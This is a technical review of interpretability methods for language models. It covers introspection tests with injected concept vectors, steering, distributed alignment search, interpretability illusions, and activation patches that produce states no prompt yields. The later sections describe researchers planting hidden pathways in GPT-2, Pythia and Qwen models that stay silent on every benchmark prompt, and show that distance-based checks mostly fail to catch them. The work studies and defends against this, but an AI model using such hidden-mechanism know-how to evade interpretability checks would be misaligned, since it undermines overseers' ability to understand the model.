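| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −2 | 12% | 1 | 73% |

These invented shifts are equal, but a count of the answers would register only the second.

The post tested 14 open models and compared logits. The shift on the detection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by only 0.013 on average, with individual models ranging from −2.83 to +4.14. The best predictor of the shift was the starting value of g, which tended to move towards zero from either side. In a second test, the prompt asked about one concept, and the experimenter injected either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the prompt.

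The second result is strong evidence against concept-specific reports in these models, at least in one-word answers. The first is less decisive. If the gap only shrinks, the chance of "yes" can rise to 50% but no higher, so confident detections need some further cause. The tests also covered seven depths and five strengths, whereas Lindsey's effect was concentrated around one layer, so averaging across all the settings could hide it.

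### Replications on open models

Hahami and colleagues found the same problem in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. After correction for the model's preference for "no", detection looked 97.3% accurate at the best setting. But injection had raised g about as much on factual questions (3.22) as on the detection question (3.19), and the two shifts correlated at 0.999 across all 40 settings. Since g started at −3.96, the model on average still favoured "no" at that best setting.

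They then designed two tasks in which a general push towards "yes" would not help. In one, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In the other, the model identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the vector was injected after the first few layers. So some information about the injection reaches the model's answer, even when its yes/no reports are uninformative.

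*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey advised, gives a more favourable account. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detected injections at modest rates, with no false positives on several versions of the prompt. Its base version, before the final stages of training, claimed a detection in about 40% of trials whether or not a vector had been injected. In OLMo, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the difference between injected and ordinary trials first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

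They also tested whether the detected vectors simply contain more of a direction that favours "yes". If so, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both the difference between the two vectors and its reverse triggered detection. A single "yes" direction therefore can't be the full explanation, though any disturbance might still shrink the gap between "No" and "yes". In the circuit they traced, features shortly after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that promote a default "No". So injection does weaken the "No", but through a mechanism learned in training. Naming the concept depends mostly on separate, later layers.

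In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected the vector only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then removed it before asking the question. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through stored states that later tokens attend to. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

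Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. The model could pick several of the nine concepts from a list, though it never picked cats or bread. Answers to unrelated factual questions barely changed, but this control again measured probabilities, not logits. Answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, in some conditions more than answers to the question about injection. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

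### Information in the state and information in the report

In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues asked how hard it is to locate an injection in the first place. They altered one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe, which they trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. With an injection in the first layer, four times as long as a typical state, the results for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 were:

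| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could easily recover the information long before the model could report it. Some of the information was there before any training, since the probe reached 37.2% on the untrained network, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In separate tests on untrained networks with even stronger injections, a probe could still identify the altered sentence at above-chance rates 256 tokens after the list ended.

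Attention copies traces of a large disturbance to later positions whether or not the model has been trained. A model that locates the disturbance may only need to learn to turn these traces into a number, which requires much less than a general ability to inspect its own computation. However, the comparison does not show that the model uses the same signal as the probe. The released model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6, so a poor score at one layer is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task.

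### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model often made up an answer, but from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on its hidden states perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. This gap between what a probe detects and what the model reports has a counterpart in steering.

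Adding the difference of means between familiar and unfamiliar names, which was intended to make the model refuse, instead produced more invented answers. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, left the refusal rate unchanged. Adding a detection direction built from the unembedding rows of cautious opening words cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. This direction had a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with a direction built from refusal words, compared with −0.06 for the difference of means.

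Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions about subtle inventions, such as a treaty that never existed, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The rotation may not have caused the rise, because the comparison was with no intervention rather than with the unrotated direction at the same strength. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

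Researchers cannot use the cosine to predict whether steering will work either. A difference of means for the code-block marks was also nearly at right angles to the direction that reliably removed them. Many different directions can detect the same property, so a direction's angle to one of them is weak evidence of whether it controls that property. Researchers have to test the direction by intervening on it.

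### How often function vectors transfer

Success in one model is also limited evidence that steering will work in another. Da Silva and colleagues evaluated steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy after inserting the vector with accuracy on a prompt containing five examples. The table gives the share of combinations that reached each level.

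| Method | At least half of five-example accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer found | 69% | 35% |

The search figures are generous because they take the best result from many settings. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half the accuracy that five examples give. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking these failures to the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size or the other architectural features they checked. A failure is not evidence that the model lacks a representation of the task, because the model may store the task in a form that this method does not capture.

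### A chosen direction with a natural strength

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) remove the free choice of strength. They use pairs of prompts that ask the same kind of question but require different intermediate concepts. For example, when a prompt asks about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model must identify "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". To obtain a direction for a concept, they ask the model to remember it and average the hidden states over a neutral sentence that follows, after subtracting the usual background.

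The swap then removes the source concept from the hidden state and adds the partner concept. In outline, with directions c and d for the two concepts,

h̃ = h − (part of h along c) + s·d

where s comes from the model's state on the unedited partner prompt. The researchers choose the directions, but the model's own activity sets the strength, and they do not adjust it to improve the results. Like resampling, this requires a partner prompt, but it brings over only one concept from it.

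In 2,400 trials per model, they checked whether the partner's answer entered the ten highest-ranked tokens and whether the original answer left them, both of which are required for a clean swap.

| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten (Llama 3.3, 70B) | Original answer still in top ten (Llama 3.3, 70B) | Clean swap (Llama 3.3, 70B) | Clean swap (Qwen 3.6, 27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and add | 60.2% | 3.8% | 59.0% | 15.7% |
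| Add only | 58.0% | 8.3% | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Remove only | 5.4% | 41.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 1.7% | 92.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Removing the source concept suppresses the old answer but does not produce the new one, which depends mostly on the added direction. The top ten is a lenient test, and most swaps in the Qwen model still failed it. These failures are informative because Gong and colleagues fixed the added concept at its natural strength in the partner prompt and could not keep increasing it until the answer changed. The edited state is still one that neither prompt produced, since it combines that concept with everything else from the source prompt.

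## Replacing only part of a hidden state

Gong and colleagues took only the strength of one concept from the partner prompt and left the rest of the hidden state alone. Subspace patching is the general form of this middle course. The experimenter keeps most of the current state and copies over only its component along one direction, or within a small subspace, from another run. If h is the current state, h' the state from the other run and v a direction of length 1, the patched state is

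h̃ = h + (v·h' − v·h) v

This is the one-coordinate edit described earlier, except that the other run supplies the target value, v·h'. For a subspace with k dimensions, let V be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula becomes

h̃ = h + V Vᵀ (h' − h)

If h = (2, 1), h' = (1, 8) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h and h' have coordinates 2 and 7 along v, so the patch adds 5v = (3, 4) to h and gives (5, 5). Both entries have changed, but the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1. Replacing the whole state would have given (1, 8). The patched state still depends on the current prompt, which makes this a soft intervention.

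### How DAS learns what to swap

The formula does not say which direction to use. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns it by gradient descent. Their motivating example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

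h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Suppose the current input is (0, 1) and the other input is (1, 1). If the network stores x1 somewhere, copying that value from the other input's run into the current one should change the answer from false to true.

| Edit | Hidden state | h1 + h2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
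| Copy unit h1 | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Copy the coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Copying a single unit fails because each unit mixes x1 and x2, whereas the coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x1. With (1, 0) as the other input, copying that coordinate still gives "true", even though the network answers "false" on both the original input and (1, 0). Swapping the whole hidden state would reproduce the "false" from the (1, 0) run.

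In a larger network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS searches for it:

1. Write down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable. One of the tasks was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). The variable could be the truth value of w = x.
2. Choose a location and a number of dimensions k. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) picks the token position by patching the full state first.
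3. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source. The algorithm's answer is the training target.
4. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two hidden states by a rotation matrix R. Copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the later layers finish.
5. Adjust R to make the target answers more probable, keeping the network's weights frozen.

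The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also sets the size of the subspace.

On the equality task, a small network reached an IIA of 100% (chance is 50%) in its first layer for the algorithm that computes both equalities. A search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached 60%. The alternative hypothesis that the network stores the first object scored about 50%. These scores are on the training pairs, so they show how well a rotation can fit more than how well it generalises.

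DAS can score perfectly for a variable that the network doesn't store. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to a BERT model trained on sentences with and without negation, and found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another. A second rotation then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The network had stored something like "dog" and "mammal" at that location, not the relation between them.

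### A direction that combines two unrelated parts

To change the answer, a direction needs a coordinate that differs between the two inputs, and later layers must respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that these two properties can come from different places. Their toy network, rewritten here as a component with two units and a bypass b, computes

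h1 = x, h2 = 0, b = x

y = 2·h2 + b

The output always equals the input and comes entirely through the bypass. Unit h1 varies with the input, but nothing downstream uses it, so it is causally disconnected. Unit h2 can affect the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 on every input. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5.

| What the patch copies | Component's state | y |
|---|---|---|
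| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The whole component | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The coordinate along (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 2) | 5 |

The last patch produces exactly the answer for the other input. The two inputs have coordinates 0.71 and 3.54 along the diagonal, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, which raises h1 and h2 by 2 each. The coordinates differ only because of h1, but the patch changes the output only by setting h2 to 2, a value no input gives it.

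Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP takes the stream as input, so its activations vary with the information being passed, and some combination of its neurons can write almost any direction back to the stream. Many directions in the space of activations also have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 MLP neurons feed into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in neuron space are disconnected from the output.

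### The IOI and factual-recall experiments

They tested this on the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little to IOI. The prompts in each pair differed only in which name came first. They used DAS to search for one direction carrying this order in each of two places at the last token: the MLP's neurons and the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average, and a negative figure means the patch increased the difference in favour of the right one.

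| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that provably cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the toy network. The residual direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, which is independent evidence that the model uses it.

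Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names and sentence templates. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contained nothing learned about names, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, or when they replaced the whole MLP activation. They also showed that a small weight edit of the kind Meng and colleagues use to change facts is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in layers 20 to 35. This may explain why such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

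### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is probably common, but they reject the word "illusion". They argue that the same network has more than one correct description. In the toy network, let s = (h1 + h2)/√2 and d = (h1 − h2)/√2. Then

y = √2·s − √2·d + b

This equals x − x + x on every ordinary input. The component now appears to carry two copies of the input with opposite signs, and the patch along the diagonal changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network.

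Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the original toy network, the bypass is a third unit of the same layer, and copying that unit is a legitimate patch. Its direction also has a disconnected part, and removing it leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), with which they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this vector has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled to that length, the vector gives the full 5. The illusory direction leaves a parallel vector, so it gives 5 too. The test therefore cannot distinguish good from illusory directions in the three-unit version, although it can when the bypass lies outside the patched component.

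Their objections to the experiments vary in strength. They regard a 4.2% switch rate as finding nothing, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing any answer. This is true, but the average logit difference in IOI is about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it lowers it by roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues observe that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

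The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. A direction that makes the model output "Rome" regardless of the landmark would pass this test.

Wu and colleagues then ran DAS on 200 IOI pairs and tested it on an unseen template. They measured an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. The two groups mainly disagree about what the MLP result means.

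Makelov and colleagues had already considered in their paper whether two signals might be cancelling. They think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP along the route, especially since circuits tend to use few components. The experiment with random weights also suggests that the direction can arise from linear algebra alone. These arguments make cancellation implausible as a general explanation but do not rule it out for a particular layer.

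Later work has mostly treated the problem as real. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, instead of selecting them for their patching effect. That criterion would not favour separating s from d, because they are equal on every input.

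### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses a rotation, but Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable map would also fit the definition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
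- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a sufficiently flexible map recover the input from the hidden state and compute any variable from that input. The third lets the map send each swapped state to a hidden state that produces the required answer. The map can therefore perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

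Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening clause of an IOI prompt. The map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

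Rotations have a weaker version of the same problem. In the original DAS study, rotations could not raise IIA above chance on the equality task in small random networks, but they could in random networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input.

One defence of causal abstraction is to restrict the map, for example to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps followed the model's own performance during training much more closely than the IIA of nonlinear maps. But some linear maps scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on this evidence. The restriction is reasonable if there is separate evidence that the model stores the variable linearly. Without that evidence, a linear search may miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly.

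Another defence is to require that a map also work on examples unlike those used to train it. The nonlinear map for IOI fitted familiar names perfectly but scored poorly when the training and test prompts used different names. Wu and colleagues had likewise insisted on testing DAS this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that an explanation should show what would happen if things were different, and by that standard a map that fails on new names explains little.

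Neither defence identifies a unique algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for evidence that several algorithms can align with the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

### Comparing a partial swap with a full one

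A full swap at the same location is a useful check on a partial one. If swapping one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole component does not, the component may contain cancelling signals or a dormant pathway. In either case, its natural activation as a whole does not carry the information to the output.

A larger effect from the partial swap than from the full swap does not prove that the direction is illusory. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the full swap (140.7% versus 123.6%). The full swap brings in everything else that differs between the runs, and some of it may work against the change. DAS also selects its direction for the size of the effect, while a full swap involves no such choice.

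Some partial swaps are guaranteed to succeed, as a full swap is after the last layer. For example, copying only the coordinate along u_Mary − u_John just before the unembedding reproduces the other run's logit difference between Mary and John, apart from the effect of normalisation.

A partial swap is most informative when the hypothesised algorithm predicts an answer that neither run gives. In the AND network, for example, combining two runs that each gave "false" produced "true". That result shows that later layers can combine the copied coordinate with the rest of the current state as the algorithm predicts, although the combined state may be one that no prompt produces.

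## When the patched state is one the model never produces itself

A patch can combine ordinary values into a hidden state that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues measured this effect for several common interventions and worked out when it undermines researchers' conclusions (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025).

### How natural values combine into an unnatural state

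Suppose a model's natural states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies √2 × r from the centre, about 41% further than the furthest natural states.

Most other shapes have the same problem. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between points in a region always produces another point in the region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If the region is also convex, with no dents or holes, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Natural states are unlikely to form such a box, because every coordinate would have to vary over its full range regardless of the others. Replacing the whole state at one position avoids the problem at that position, though later layers still combine the replacement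 with states from the current prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that adding a chosen vector to a model's activations almost surely creates a state that no prompt produces. Prompts are discrete, so their states are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered state nearly always falls between them. An exact match is a very strict standard, though, because moving a state by a billionth of its length would usually break the match without noticeably changing the output. It is more useful to know how far a state has moved and whether later layers respond to it differently.

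Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to measure how far patched states were from natural ones. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. They then subtracted a baseline, the distance between two sets of natural states.

| Intervention | States compared |
|---|---|
| Adding a difference of means that changes which attribute the model links to which entity | Llama 3, 8B: 100 contexts, four token positions, averaged over all layers |
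| Replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it | Llama 3, 8B: 2,000 states from layer 25 |
| Swapping a subspace found by a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size | A Llama-based model: 1,000 states |

All three interventions moved states away from the natural distribution. The autoencoder result applies even when researchers plan to change only one feature, because writing the reconstruction back already alters the rest of the state. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that studies using these methods are wrong. The effect of an unnatural state depends on how later layers process it.

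### Harmless and pernicious divergence

If a patch moves the state outside its natural distribution in a way that doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that computes h1 − h2 and 2·h1 − 2·h2. Adding (1, 1) to the state changes neither result, and neither does adding (100, 100), although that could take the state far outside its natural range. Similarly, a ReLU returns 0 for both −1 and −50, so replacing one with the other has no further effect.

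In a less obvious case, two coordinates rise and fall together, so that (1, 1) and (5, 5) are natural states but (5, 1) is not. Suppose the next layer uses only the sign of the second coordinate. Copying that coordinate from (1, 1) into (5, 5) produces the unnatural state (5, 1), but the next layer responds exactly as it would to (5, 5) because the second coordinate is still positive.

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway in a way that undermines the researcher's claim. The pathway might produce the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts, so that the experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis. The dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is an example. Alternatively, the pathway might have no visible effect during the experiment but change the model's behaviour in some other context.

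### A class flip through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a difference of means activates a hidden pathway. The hidden state has four coordinates, which feed into three units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is s = u1 + u2 + u3, and the network assigns the input to class A if s is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the vector that should turn B into A is

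v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| State | Coordinates | u1 | u2 | u3 | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

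Adding v moves both B states into class A, so by the usual measure the intervention works on both. But the first flip comes entirely from u3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The second flip comes from u1, the unit that detects the first A state in an ordinary run. If we switch u3 off, the first patched state goes back to class B and the second stays in class A.

As a different check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The silent unit then stays off and the flip disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the flip. This check is too strict in their own example. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the network scores as 0. The check therefore also removes the second flip, even though that flip never used the silent unit. A mean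 patch with the class-A average would also give the answer "B".

### Changes that appear only in another context

An extended version of the network shows how a patch can seem safe and still cause trouble later. It has three possible answers, and the one with the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter:

score A = u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3

score B = 0.25

score C = u3 + c − 1

The term c stands for information from the surrounding context. For the first patched state, u3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. If the experimenter runs every test with c = 0, the answer is always "A" and the patch looks successful. But at c = 1, the answer is "C". On the natural states u3 is 0, so "C" can win only when c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the network answers "C" only because of the patch.

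Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling one out would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible. They recommend that researchers test the same intervention in several contexts and report how far their interventions move the hidden state, excluding movement that provably has no effect on later layers.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice. Its patches barely changed the model's first-token predictions (a divergence of 0.003, compared with 0.236 for the paper's main effect) and left 92–99% of the continuation tokens unchanged. Because stable output cannot rule out dormant changes, the paper also reports the displacement itself. For patches stronger than the natural difference, it interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

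### Training a patch to stay near natural states

Researchers can also try to prevent unnatural states when they learn a subspace. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) introduced the counterfactual latent loss for comparing two networks when one of them, such as a brain, does not allow interventions. Grant and colleagues adapted it to DAS. Suppose a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value from the source prompt and the others keep their current values. The experimenter finds natural inputs with exactly that combination of values and averages their hidden states to obtain a target, h*. The loss is

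L = ½ ‖h̃ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h̃, h*)

where h̃ is the patched state. It is small when the patched state is close to the target and points the same way. During training, the experimenter multiplies L by a weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

In a language model, giving the new loss a small weight brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. Grant and colleagues also tested the loss on an artificial dataset of ten classes arranged on a grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise, and applied it only to the directions that DAS had identified as causal. Training on the usual DAS loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along those directions and an accuracy of 99.7%. Training on the new loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%.

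The new loss also helped when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes. Only some of the alignments were trained with the new loss, so this relationship may partly reflect other effects of the loss.

Staying close to natural states reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Their loss also penalises both harmless and pernicious departures. The target can also be a problem because it is an average. If class were the only variable in the four-coordinate network, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B.

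### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a pernicious intervention in a trained model, where nobody knows which successes came from the natural mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint from September 2026, Liu and Chen created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

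The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and pronoun choice. In the first, the model had to continue a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In the second, it had to choose a pronoun after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that". The prompts came in pairs, and an intervention succeeded if the model gave the answer appropriate to the other prompt.

A planted unit in a later layer computes

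a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen measured u·x on every prompt in the benchmark and set the threshold b slightly above the highest value. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model answers them as before. It becomes active only when an intervention pushes the layer's input further along u than any of the prompts does.

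Each altered model contained 24 of these units. Half had directions along which the natural inputs vary a lot, so that overshooting a natural direction could activate them. The others had directions along which natural inputs hardly vary. The four kinds of pathway differed in how they influenced the answer:

| Pathway | How it acts | Does any single unit leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units write directly to the residual stream | Yes |
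| Hijack | Extra input drives one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | Extra input drives 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | Extra input drives 128 neurons, each capped at its usual limits | No |

Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, differences of means at various strengths, and directions learned by DAS. They then recalculated each patched run with the planted pathways switched off. A successful intervention counted as a wrong-mechanism success if it no longer gave the expected answer. This is the same check as switching off u3 in the small network, except that in a real model the researchers know which pathways to switch off only because they planted them.

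### Why distance from natural states is a poor warning

An obvious way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to look for patched states that are far from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

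On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state and distance from a flat surface fitted to the nearest 30 natural states both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathways. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. On subject–verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking shift in the activations, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. A threshold on distance would then reject good patches and accept bad ones. Distance is more useful when failed interventions are included. For the three pathways visible in single units, the nearest-neighbour measure then scored 0.65 to 0.84 at finding interventions in which the pathway supplied most of the decision. But the measure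 fails on successful interventions, which are the ones researchers draw their conclusions from.

Two other methods gave inconsistent results. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much natural states vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues scored from 0.23 to 0.87. It isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to ordinary states and checks whether the output changes. This test did clearly better in a small artificial network, where it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless departures at a setting that caught 90% of pernicious ones, while the three distance measures flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

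These results apply to checks already in use, such as the one in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. It labels a patch pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2 and its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. A genuine patch with a large effect could easily meet both conditions. Mahalanobis distance also grows with the number of dimensions. Samples from a 768-dimensional normal distribution typically lie about √768 ≈ 28 from the mean, so without rescaling, nearly all of them would exceed the threshold of 2.

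*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions on Gemma 3 partly by showing that the patched states remained similar in direction and length to natural ones. A better argument is that the interventions moved the states by similar amounts at different token positions but had the reported effect at only one. General disruption would not explain that pattern, though a hidden pathway specific to that position still could.

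### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector examines the computation after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, it records the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, the logit difference (LD) should fall:

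score = max(0, loss of LD in favour of the answer) / (typical size of LD on natural prompts)

Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 4, clamping changes it to −1, and a typical natural value is 5. Clamping lowers the logit difference by 5, and dividing this drop by the natural value gives a score of 5 / 5 = 1. In the four-coordinate network, u3 is always 0 on natural A states, so clamping removes the first flip and leaves the second unchanged.

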